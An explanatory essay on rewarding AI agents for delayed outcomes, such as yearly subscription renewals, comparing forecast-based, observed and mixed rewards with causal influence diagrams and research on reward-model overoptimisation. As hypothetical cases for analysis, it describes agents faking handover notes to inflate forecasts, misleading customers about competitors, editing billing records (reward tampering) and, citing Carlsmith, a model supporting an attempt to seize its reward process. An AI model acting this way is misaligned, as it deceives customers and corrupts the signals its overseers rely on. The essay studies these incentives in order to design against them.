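# Incentives to manipulate forecasts and delayed outcomes when AI agents are trained on long-term results

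## Two ways to reward an agent for results that arrive late

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward, without showing it the right answer. After the system acts, it receives a numerical score for how well the action went, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use this method to train AI agents, which are systems, usually built on language models, that carry out a task in many steps by searching, writing code, sending messages or changing settings in other software.

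Some tasks can be scored at once, such as answering a maths question or writing a program that must pass tests. But many of the results people want from work appear only later, such as whether a customer renews a subscription after a year, whether other researchers cite a paper, or whether code stays in use or has to be rewritten. A developer who wants to train an agent on such results can reward it based on a forecast of the result, or wait and reward it based on the result itself. An agent rewarded on a forecast may learn to make the forecast optimistic, while one rewarded on the result may learn to influence the people and records that the result depends on.

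### From reward to behaviour

In the textbook loop that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including text that works as a command to other software. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and for long tasks the reward is often a single number for the whole rollout.

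The *update* turns that number into a change of behaviour. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If four attempts earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, and the attempts differ from it by +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The update makes the steps of the best attempt more likely and the steps of the two worst less likely, in proportion to these differences. It does not depend on why the best attempt scored well, so if that attempt contained a careful data import and a flattering note to the evaluator, the update reinforces both.

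### The renewal example

Suppose a company sells business software on yearly contracts. An agent sets up each new customer's account: it imports data, chooses settings, invites staff, answers their first questions and leaves a handover note. The rollout ends the same afternoon. The company cares about whether the customer renews twelve months later, and historically 60% do.

The day after the customer's first day of use, the company could have a second model, the *forecaster*, read the log of the set-up and that first day and estimate the probability that the customer will renew. If the forecast is 0.72, the agent's reward is 0.72. Or the company could wait twelve months and give a reward of 1 if the billing system records a renewal and 0 if it does not.

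### What waiting costs

The recorded renewal is more trustworthy, but an agent learns slowly from it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord points out that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, however long the rollout, and carries the full bit only when the agent succeeds half the time. At a 60% renewal rate, it carries 0.97 bits. Ord quotes Steve Newman on training agents for month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..." The company can run many accounts at once, but if a better way of importing data raised renewal from 60% to 65%, it would still need roughly 1,500 accounts for each method and a year's wait to distinguish the improvement from luck by the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power).

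The next difficulty is having to wait a year for each result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), considers training a model to maximise a company's profit by running many year-long attempts, and rejects the idea because "there isn't enough time". Recommender systems have had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Progressive Horizon Learning*, by Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues at Amazon, describes retention metrics that take several months to mature. Until then the system has to collect data using something simple, such as random recommendations, and the company loses business as a result.

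By the time the results arrive, they describe the work of an older version of the agent. How much this matters for the training algorithm is not settled. In the experiments of *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that old rollouts still contained usable signal, and traced the damage to one class of updates, which make text less likely when the current policy has already moved away from it. The method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) kept its accuracy between 46.32% and 46.64% as the delay before resynchronisation grew from 8 updates to 128. Better algorithms can therefore probably solve much of the problem. But these experiments measure age in training updates, and do not cover a year in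 which prices, competitors and customers also change. No algorithm can learn from an old rollout what next year's customers will want. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) identifies even a delay of weeks as a problem, because a stale policy is particularly bad at recommending new titles.

### Predicted, observed and mixed reward

With *predicted reward*, the company doesn't wait for the outcome. It gives the agent a reward equal to the forecast, *f*, the day after the set-up and never adjusts that reward later. Advertising systems already do something similar. For example, *DMRL* (2026) includes a model that predicts long-term reward from early signals after an intervention.

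Rewarding an agent with a forecast is faster than waiting for the outcome, and it also makes the reward less noisy. For HeartSteps, a health app, *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) replaces the reward with its predicted average given some intermediate signals, because that average varies less. The reduction can be large. A renewal that happens 60% of the time has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If a forecaster assigns 0.5 to half the accounts and 0.7 to the other half, the mean is still 0.6 but the variance is 0.01. The forecast varies less because it excludes bankruptcies, mergers and other chance events that nobody could have foreseen on day two.

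This substitution is safe under a strong condition. The agent's work must affect renewal only through things the forecaster sees, and the forecaster must weigh them correctly whatever the agent does, even if no agent has done it before. Statisticians call a short-term measure of this kind a surrogate. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) note that one earlier algorithm for customer retention assumed perfect surrogates, and they design their own for imperfect ones.

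With *observed reward*, the agent's reward is the recorded outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0. The company stores the rollout and fills in the reward once the outcome has been recorded. *FutureWorld* (2026), a live training environment for agents that forecast news events, has the infrastructure to do this. It saves each rollout with a date for looking up the outcome, retrieves the outcome on that date if it is available, and then computes the reward.

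A *mixed design* gives the agent a reward based on the forecast now and corrects it later. In its simplest form, the agent receives the forecast *f* the next day and *y* − *f* after twelve months, so the total is the actual outcome *y*. For an account with a forecast of 0.72, the correction is +0.28 if the customer renews and −0.72 if the customer leaves. The agent starts learning immediately, and an optimistic forecast doesn't increase its total reward, provided the correction arrives and the training algorithm gives it the same weight as the first reward.

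Large companies use similar designs. A Netflix member may start a show on the first day and take several weeks to finish it, so Pan and colleagues compute the reward from the feedback that has arrived plus a prediction of the rest. The prediction improves as more feedback comes in. They don't use members' renewals as the reward because they judged that impractical on its own. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that listeners will stay engaged with over 60 days. Zhang and colleagues built a statistical filter that updates an estimate of a show's long-term engagement, and the uncertainty of that estimate, each day as listening data arrive. In a live A/B test, the filter gave significant benefits over a version without the early signals, and it now runs in production.

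Those results are good evidence that forecasts can speed up learning, but weak evidence about manipulation, because a system that picks a podcast has few ways to influence its own reward. It does not write to the listener or edit the database. Even without manipulation, an accurate forecaster does not guarantee good training. Pan and colleagues report that models with better offline metrics often produced flat or even negative results for members in live tests. Research on language-model agents has begun to convert forecasts of eventual success into rewards for single steps, rewarding each rise in the forecast. *The Predictive--Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) examines the same conversion in a card game and tests separately whether the predictor is accurate and whether the learner benefits from it.

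### How a forecaster learns from resolved events

A forecaster can itself learn by reinforcement from outcomes that become known later. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about events due to resolve after it. The forecaster, the language model Qwen3-32B, received only material published up to the cutoff and produced a probability *p*. A separate model, the resolver, then used later news to determine what had happened, without ever seeing the forecasts.

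The reward was the log score: the logarithm of *p* if the event happened, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* if it did not. The model made four forecasts for each event, and GRPO compared their scores. Suppose the forecasts were 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happened. The log scores are −1.61, −0.69, −0.36 and −0.11, with an average of −0.69. The update then makes the reasoning behind 0.9 and 0.7 more likely and the reasoning behind 0.2 less likely, with almost no effect on the reasoning behind 0.5. Had the event not happened, the forecast of 0.9 would have scored −2.30, the lowest of the four, and been penalised most. Over thousands of events, this teaches the model to make confident forecasts only where they improve its score.

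Turtel and colleagues measured the gain with the Brier score, among other metrics. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Brier score and the log score are both *proper* scoring rules, which means a forecaster does best, on average, by giving its true belief. In the renewal example, a forecaster that knows only the base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.24 if it always answers 0.6, and a worse score of 0.33 if it always answers 0.9.

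After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus went from 0.2472 to 0.1793, an improvement of 27%. On 500 questions generated automatically in the same way as the training set, it went from 0.2432 to 0.1979. The untrained model had done barely better than always answering 50%. A model seven times larger, without the training, scored 0.2111 and 0.2260 on the two sets. The trained model's forecasts were also better *calibrated*, which is a property of many forecasts taken together. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that among events with a well-calibrated forecast of 0.7, about 30% should not happen. The basic finding does not seem to depend on one scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with several different rules, and each had a lower Brier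 score than the untrained model on 965 held-out questions.

The software company could use the same method on its old accounts. It would show the forecaster what was visible the day after each set-up and use the renewal recorded a year later as the answer. But Turtel and colleagues trained on events that had already resolved, such as elections and court decisions, whose outcomes do not depend on the model. They did not test what happens when forecasts affect the world. This matters a great deal when a forecaster's predictions are used to reward an agent, because the agent produces some of the information the forecaster uses.

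### How far ahead the reward reaches

The choice of reward also changes how much of the future counts in training. Carlsmith defines the *incentivised episode* as the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the training update for that action. He distinguishes it from the "intuitive episode", which is whatever unit the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. In the account set-up, the intuitive episode is one afternoon under every design, but the incentivised episode can be far longer.

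With observed reward, the update has to wait for the renewal, so anything the agent causes within twelve months can raise or lower its reward. With predicted reward, that period ends when the forecaster makes its forecast, even though the forecast is about month twelve. Carlsmith discusses almost exactly this case in a footnote, where a supervisor predicts an action's later consequences and rewards the model on the prediction. He decides not to count those consequences, because they have not yet happened and so cannot have caused the update. He notes that in the limit of perfect prediction, the two kinds of training could produce identical updates. Real forecasters are imperfect, so an agent can gain by raising the forecast without producing the predicted outcome.

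| Design | Reward if a customer forecast at 0.72 renews | Reward if that customer leaves | Incentivised episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.72 the next day | 0.72 the next day | About a day |
| Observed | 1 after twelve months | 0 after twelve months | Twelve months |
| Mixed | 0.72 the next day, then +0.28 | 0.72 the next day, then −0.72 | Twelve months |

An agent might send a series of messages that makes the customer reluctant to switch supplier, a plan that produces results in month eleven. Under predicted reward, the agent gets nothing extra for this plan unless the forecaster detects signs of it on day two. Under observed reward, the agent is rewarded for any renewals the plan brings. Carlsmith makes the point more generally, arguing that in a month-long episode, a model that seeks reward within the episode would have an incentive to support an attempt to seize the reward process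 if the attempt increased its reward within the month.

The incentivised episode limits what training directly rewards, but Carlsmith stresses that a model trained on short episodes could still develop long-term goals. Developers also can't be completely sure of the episode's length from the training design. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), in which a simple agent could take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Under a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which used only each day's reward, agents learned to take the point. Under Q-learning, which was also supposed to ignore later days, some agents learned to give nearly 90% of the time.

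### Four places where the agent could act on its reward

In the renewal example, the agent's actions can affect its reward in four places. The first is the forecaster's input. The agent writes the handover note and much of the log, and it can prompt the customer's staff into the kind of first-day activity that usually precedes a renewal. The second is the forecaster's training data, which will include accounts the agent set up if the company retrains the forecaster every year on finished accounts. The third is the decision of whoever signs the renewal at the customer's firm, because the agent talks to them and chooses their default settings. The fourth is the billing system, where a renewal entry counts whether or not anyone at the customer's firm meant to renew.

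## Which parts of the world each reward gives an agent reason to control

An agent has a reason to influence the billing system only if its actions can affect that system and its reward depends on it. The same is true of the forecaster's input, the forecaster's training data and the person who signs the renewal. To check both conditions for a given reward, researchers draw a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what affects what in a training set-up, and follow the arrows from the agent's choice to its reward.

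### Nodes and arrows

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Howard and Matheson described them in 1984. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a version to study AI agents in which every arrow stands for a causal effect. Each diagram has a *decision node* for the agent's choice, a *utility node* for the quantity the agent maximises (here, its reward) and *chance nodes* for everything else, including what other people do. An arrow from a burglar alarm to a phone call from the security company means that setting off the alarm could bring a call. Getting the company to call would not set off the alarm. An arrow into the decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses, such as the contents of the customer's old data files. The arrows cannot form a loop.

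The diagram contains no numbers. A complete model adds the probability of each value of a node for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. One diagram therefore fits many models, and developers can draw it when they know roughly what affects what but not how strongly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses this method to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

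The test below applies to diagrams with a single decision, but an agent setting up an account takes many actions. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest treating the agent's whole policy as a single decision. This works only if the diagram contains one agent, and the diagram no longer shows which step an incentive belongs to. In the renewal example, the decision node then represents how the agent carries out the entire set-up.

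### A test for reasons to control something

The 2019 paper tested for *intervention incentives*. An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if freely controlling that variable would let it earn more reward. To find possible incentives in the diagram, the analyst first removes arrows into the decision from information that an optimal agent can ignore. The agent may have an intervention incentive on any variable that still has a chain of arrows leading to the utility node.

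The 2019 test also flags things that the agent can't influence, or probably can't. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. Similarly, a customer's budget for next year affects whether the customer renews, so the test flags the budget under observed reward, although nothing the agent does during the set-up is likely to change it.

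*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, introduced the term *instrumental control incentive*, which applies only to things the agent can influence. The paper explains it with a thought experiment in which the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through some variable X, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

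Let *U* be the reward under an optimal policy. Let *U*(X as under *d*) be the reward if the agent keeps to that policy but X takes the value it would have had under an alternative action *d*. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, the average of *U*(X as under *d*) differs from the average of *U* in some situation and for some *d*.

An incentive on X is possible if and only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. (X can also be the utility node itself.) Carey and colleagues prove that without such a chain, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the reward, so swapping the value of X does not affect the reward. If there is a chain, they construct a model in which every node on it copies the node before it. Action 1 then earns a reward of 1, and replacing X's value with the one it would have under action 0 reduces the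 reward to 0.

If the diagram is correct and contains no chain, the incentive cannot arise, whatever numbers are chosen. A chain, however, proves only that at least one model fitting the diagram has the incentive, and that model may not be the real one. Carey's Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), therefore presents the tests as ways of ruling incentives out.

### The diagrams for the renewal example

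Suppose a careful set-up for a customer leads to a forecast of 0.72 and a true renewal chance of 70%, while a hurried one leads to a forecast of 0.64 and a true chance of 55%. The careful set-up is the agent's best choice under all three designs.

With predicted reward, the main path is

set-up → log → forecast → reward.

If only the log changed to what it would be after a hurried set-up, the reward would fall from 0.72 to 0.64, so the agent has an incentive to control the log. The same calculation shows that it has an incentive to control the forecast. If only the customer's eventual decision changed in this way, the reward would still be 0.72, because no causal path runs from the actual renewal to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that implies a similar test, under which an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from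 that outcome to its utility. An optimal agent under predicted reward therefore doesn't intentionally cause renewals, and any that it causes are side effects of raising the forecast.

The customer is still on one path to the reward, however, because the log also covers the first day of use: set-up → customer's first day → log → forecast → reward. Carey and colleagues address a similar problem in social media. A system that maximises clicks may have an incentive to change users' opinions, for example because it can more easily predict what emotional users will click on. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a model predicts from users' *original* opinions, so that changing those opinions brings no extra reward. The renewal forecaster gives customers less protection, because it uses data on how their staff behaved after the agent had dealt with them.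 A forecaster that used only the agent's own actions and the customer's file from before the set-up would be closer to the social media proposal, but it would lose some of the best early evidence.

With observed reward, the path is

set-up → customer → renewal → billing record → reward.

The agent has a reason to control every node on the path from the set-up to the reward. If only the renewal decision changed to what it would be after a hurried set-up, the average reward would fall from 0.70 to 0.55. The log and the forecast no longer matter, since the reward doesn't depend on them. If the agent can also log in to the billing system, the diagram needs another arrow directly from the set-up to the record, bypassing the customer. Changing the record this way would be a form of reward tampering, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for designs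 that keep such sensitive variables off the paths an agent optimises.

The mixed design contains both paths and two utility nodes, one for the forecast *f* and one for the later correction *y* − *f*, and the agent maximises their sum. Arrows run from the forecast to both utility nodes, so the diagram allows for an incentive to control the forecast. However, the forecast cancels out of the sum, which removes the incentive. If the forecast alone fell to 0.64, the agent would lose 0.08 the next day and regain it in the correction. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2019 that the diagram can overestimate incentives in cases like this.

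The incentive to manipulate the forecast disappears only if the cancellation is exact. If the corrections for a random 20% of accounts never arrive, the average total is 0.2*f* + 0.8*y*, and raising the forecast by 0.10 without changing the outcome earns the agent an average of 0.02. If the corrections all arrive but the algorithm gives them only 90% of the weight of the first reward, the same manipulation earns 0.01. Everitt and colleagues think an existing theorem could probably be adapted to show that almost all models have an incentive wherever the diagram permits one, which would make exact cancellation a rare exception. Even with exact cancellation, no corrections arrive during the first twelve months of training, so every update in that period follows the predicted-reward diagram.

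| Part of the world | Predicted reward | Observed reward | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the set-up and first day | On the path | Off | On the path, but cancels if corrections are exact |
| Forecast | On the path | Off | On the path, but cancels if corrections are exact |
| Customer's experience on the first day | On the path | On the path | On the path |
| Customer's decision in month twelve | Off | On the path | On the path |
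| Billing record | Off | On the path | On the path |
| Customer's budget for next year | Off | Off (the agent can't reach it) | Off (the agent can't reach it) |

All three diagrams assume that the company never retrains the forecaster on the agent's accounts. If it did, this year's renewals would affect next year's forecasts, and a diagram covering both years would need more arrows.

### Helping and misleading use the same arrow

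Under observed reward, an agent could raise a customer's chance of renewing from 60% to 70% by repairing a faulty data import. It might get the same increase by falsely telling the customer that no other supplier can read the company's files. Both actions work through the path from set-up to customer to renewal, and both add 0.10 to the average reward. The test detects that the agent can gain by influencing the customer, but not which kind of influence it would use.

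The same is true of the path through the forecast. An accurate handover note about a good import can raise the forecast, but so can a note about an import that never took place. An instrumental control incentive on the customer or the log is therefore not by itself evidence of a bad design. An agent trained on renewals would be useless without a reason to affect whether customers renew.

A more detailed diagram can separate some of these cases. The company could replace the single customer node with two, one for how well the software works and one for what the customer wrongly believes about competitors. The test would flag both because both lie on a path to the renewal, but the company could see which path it objects to. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training agents only on effects that avoid the paths a developer rules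 out. This method requires a diagram in which helping and misleading run through different nodes, and a real customer's reasons for renewing may be hard to separate this way.

### What can happen without a path

An agent can change things it has no incentive to control. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained with their method may still systematically affect a protected variable as a side effect of pursuing something else. Under predicted reward, for example, an agent might fill the log with signs of activity by sending the customer's staff constant reminders, which might annoy them enough to cancel. The agent would have caused the cancellation even though it was off the path.

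Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to control a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive to control the proxy can produce the same decisions. This applies especially to predicted reward, because a forecast is designed to be a proxy for the renewal. The better the forecast, the more the agent will behave as if it were trying to secure renewals. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a similar case in *actor-critic* training, where an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict their reward and scores them. The actor is trying only to get good scores, but it behaves as if it were trying to control the world and get more reward, even though the single-decision test finds no such incentive. They suggest using the test only where nothing else in the system adapts to the change under study, which excludes systems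 with a forecaster that keeps learning.

If the forecaster is accurate, an agent rewarded on predicted renewals gains by doing things that lead to renewals. That may be good, but the company can't assume that predicted reward will keep the agent from manipulating the customer. If pressuring customers in the first week reliably leads to renewals, a good forecaster will learn to raise its forecast when the log shows pressure.

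The diagram can also be missing arrows that nobody knew about. In a Super Mario game described by Everitt and colleagues (2019), a particular sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which gives an agent a route to a high score that someone drawing the diagram would probably leave out. The older intervention incentive is therefore still useful, because it flags the billing record under observed reward even if the developers believe the agent has no access to it. This shows them what they should protect in case they are wrong.

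### An optimal agent and a trained one

The test assumes the agent already has the best possible policy for its reward. The 2019 paper lists this assumption of perfect rationality among its limitations and calls it "almost always unrealistic", but defends it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. Carey and colleagues likewise assume an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

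A real training run is finite and can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. If the agent misleads a customer about competitors in one out of 10,000 rollouts on average, a run of 5,000 rollouts has a 61% chance of never including this behaviour. Even when it happens, its effect may be too small to distinguish from chance. The diagram uses the same arrow for an influence that doubles renewals and for one detectable only in a study of several thousand accounts.

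What the agent learns also depends on which motivations training selects. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* starts from the principle that AI systems should come to have patterns of thought, including motivations, that produce the behaviour that gets them selected in training. Several different motivations can meet that condition. An agent might care about its reward, about a long-term goal that high reward helps it reach, or about nothing in particular, and simply follow habits that earned reward in training. All of these agents could respond to the paths in the diagram during training and then behave differently when circumstances change. *Physics of RL* adds that training may favour motivations that raise reward quickly over others that would do as well in the end. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, by the same author as the original model, cautions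 that the model leaves out how an AI system's reflection might change its motivations, and that this might turn out to be the main influence on them.

Training can also produce behaviour that does not correspond to any path in the intended diagram. For example, in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some Q-learning agents gave up their own points to benefit the next day's agent.

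## Why forecasts become too high when an agent is trained to raise them

An agent trained on predicted reward gains from anything that raises the forecast. But forecasts can become too high even if the agent never tries to influence the forecaster. Training reinforces the rollouts with the highest forecasts, and some of those forecasts are high only because the forecaster overestimated the rollout.

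### Choosing the highest forecast also chooses errors

Suppose a forecast *f* is the sum of a true value *x* and an error *z* that averages zero and is independent of *x*. In the renewal example, *x* is the customer's real chance of renewing. The expected error is zero if the company picks a rollout at random, but positive if it picks the one with the highest forecast out of many, because an overestimated rollout is more likely to be picked than an underestimated one with the same true value.

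How much of a high forecast is error depends on how much *x* and *z* vary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). With errors that average zero, it is

E[*x* | *f*] = *m* + (*f* − *m*) × Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*z*)).

The left side is the average true value of the rollouts with forecast *f*. On the right, *m* is the average true value of all rollouts, and Var is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

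If *x* and *z* both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is 1/2, because they have the same distribution and so on average each contributes half of any given total. The forecasts have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 forecasts is on average about 3.55. The true value of that rollout is on average about 1.77, and the other half of its forecast is error.

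| Number of rollouts | Highest forecast | True value of the chosen rollout | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Suppose the software company can set up an account in 100 ways, whose true renewal chances average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the forecaster's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest forecast will be about 78%, but the true renewal chance for that set-up will be about 69%. By choosing it, the company makes a worthwhile gain of 9 points over the average, which is half the 18 points it expects from the forecast.

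A well-trained forecaster can correct for this. Proper scoring rules reward a forecaster for moving its estimates towards the average when its evidence is noisy. In this example, it would learn to halve the gap between each estimate and the 60% average. It would then forecast 69% for the chosen set-up and be right on average.

The correction fails once training has changed the agent. Halving was right because true value and error varied equally among the old rollouts. Suppose the agent improves until the true values of its set-ups have a standard deviation of only 1 point, while the errors still have a standard deviation of 5. The fraction in the formula then falls from 1/2 to 1/26, so only about 4% of an apparent advantage is real, but the forecaster still counts 50% of it.

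The forecaster is usually a fixed model, so it misjudges the same kind of log in the same way every time. Each update therefore reinforces whatever in the log makes the forecast too high. Random errors would instead favour different behaviour in each update and mostly average out.

### Errors that are occasionally huge

In the normal case, the true value of the chosen rollout keeps rising, but its forecast rises faster and becomes too high.

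A higher forecast can mean a lower average true value if very large errors are more common than very large true values. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. Rollouts with a forecast of 2 then have an average true value of about 0.72, which falls to about 0.20 at a forecast of 10 and about 0.02 at 100. If the errors were also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average true value at a forecast of 10 would be 5.

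A true value of 10 is practically impossible here, but about 3% of the errors are larger than 10, so a forecast of 10 almost always comes from an ordinary rollout with a huge error. As an agent pushes the forecast higher, the company gets closer to choosing rollouts at random and loses all the improvement from early training.

### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 series. They studied *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers, so they are in effect forecasters of human judgement. Because human choices are expensive to collect, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true value. This model chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs,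 and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

They then optimised answers against a proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n* draws *n* answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy with the KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the initial policy, taken over the new policy's answers. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000.

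Let *d* be the square root of the divergence and *R* the average gold reward, measured from the initial policy's average. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as optimisation continues. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. The reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-*n* curve is better tested, because Gao and colleagues chose it using results up to *n* =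 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

They point out that the formula for normal distributions can't explain a peak in the gold reward, which under that formula always rises with the proxy score. Either the errors had a different distribution, or something besides random error was involved, such as answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

Training the proxies on more data raised the gold reward and reduced its decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and their gold rewards peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring about larger models, but these policies only wrote single answers to prompts. An agent that can also influence a customer or change a log has more ways to exploit the forecaster's errors.

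### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the initial policy can be at most

σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

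*K* is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

The first term applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't select very strongly. The second applies because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The most we can learn from the data is which of those is best, and the best of *N* normal draws is on average at most √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean.

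This limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If *p* is 0.01, the gain is at most 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and at most 4.2 with 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting *K* near log(*pM*). A smaller *K* misses improvements that the data could support, while a larger one leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors with no more true value to gain. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is roughly log *n* − 1, so *n*, the number of candidates, should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the formula is only an upper limit on the gain and doesn't predict that the true value will fall once *K* is too large.

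In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in *M* only 57.1%, so returns clearly diminish. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the square-root curve, but the square-root form did fit better for the two larger proxies.

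They haven't tested the rule on human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The renewal forecaster also learns from recorded outcomes instead of comparisons, so the company couldn't just put its number of old accounts into the formula. But it's probably still true that a company with a few thousand finished accounts should stop optimising much earlier than one with millions, and that doubling the data allows only a little more optimisation.

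### An imperfect forecaster need not make things worse

If a forecaster overestimated every renewal chance by exactly 10 points, all its forecasts would be wrong, but it would still rank the rollouts correctly, so the one with the highest forecast would still be the best. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this kind of case to argue that an imperfect measure does not by itself cause the true value to decline. Citing work by Khalaf and colleagues, Wahi lists four ways the true value can change as optimisation increases: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

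Wahi illustrates the point with an agent that can produce only five outputs. The first three make up 96% of what it normally produces, and the forecaster scores them almost correctly. The fourth has a probability of 3.5% and is worth 0.40, but the forecaster scores it 0.92. The fifth has a probability of 0.5% and is worth 0.10, but the forecaster scores it 1.00. These numbers are enough to calculate exactly what best-of-*n* does.

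| Outputs drawn before choosing | Average forecast of the chosen output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With one draw, the forecaster is almost exactly right on average. An accuracy test on ordinary outputs would give little weight to its two bad errors, because the outputs that cause them are so rare. With eight draws, the chosen output is much better than the agent's usual output. With 100, it is slightly worse than one chosen at random, even though its forecast is higher than ever. A renewal forecast can't exceed 1, so it can't have the enormous errors of the Cauchy example. This case shows that more draws can make the choice worse without such errors, as long as the forecaster gives its highest scores to bad rollouts.

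Wahi then changes the forecaster so that its largest error is on the agent's most common output, which is worth 0 but scores 0.90. The true value now falls from the start. The effect depends on whether optimisation makes the misjudged outputs more common.

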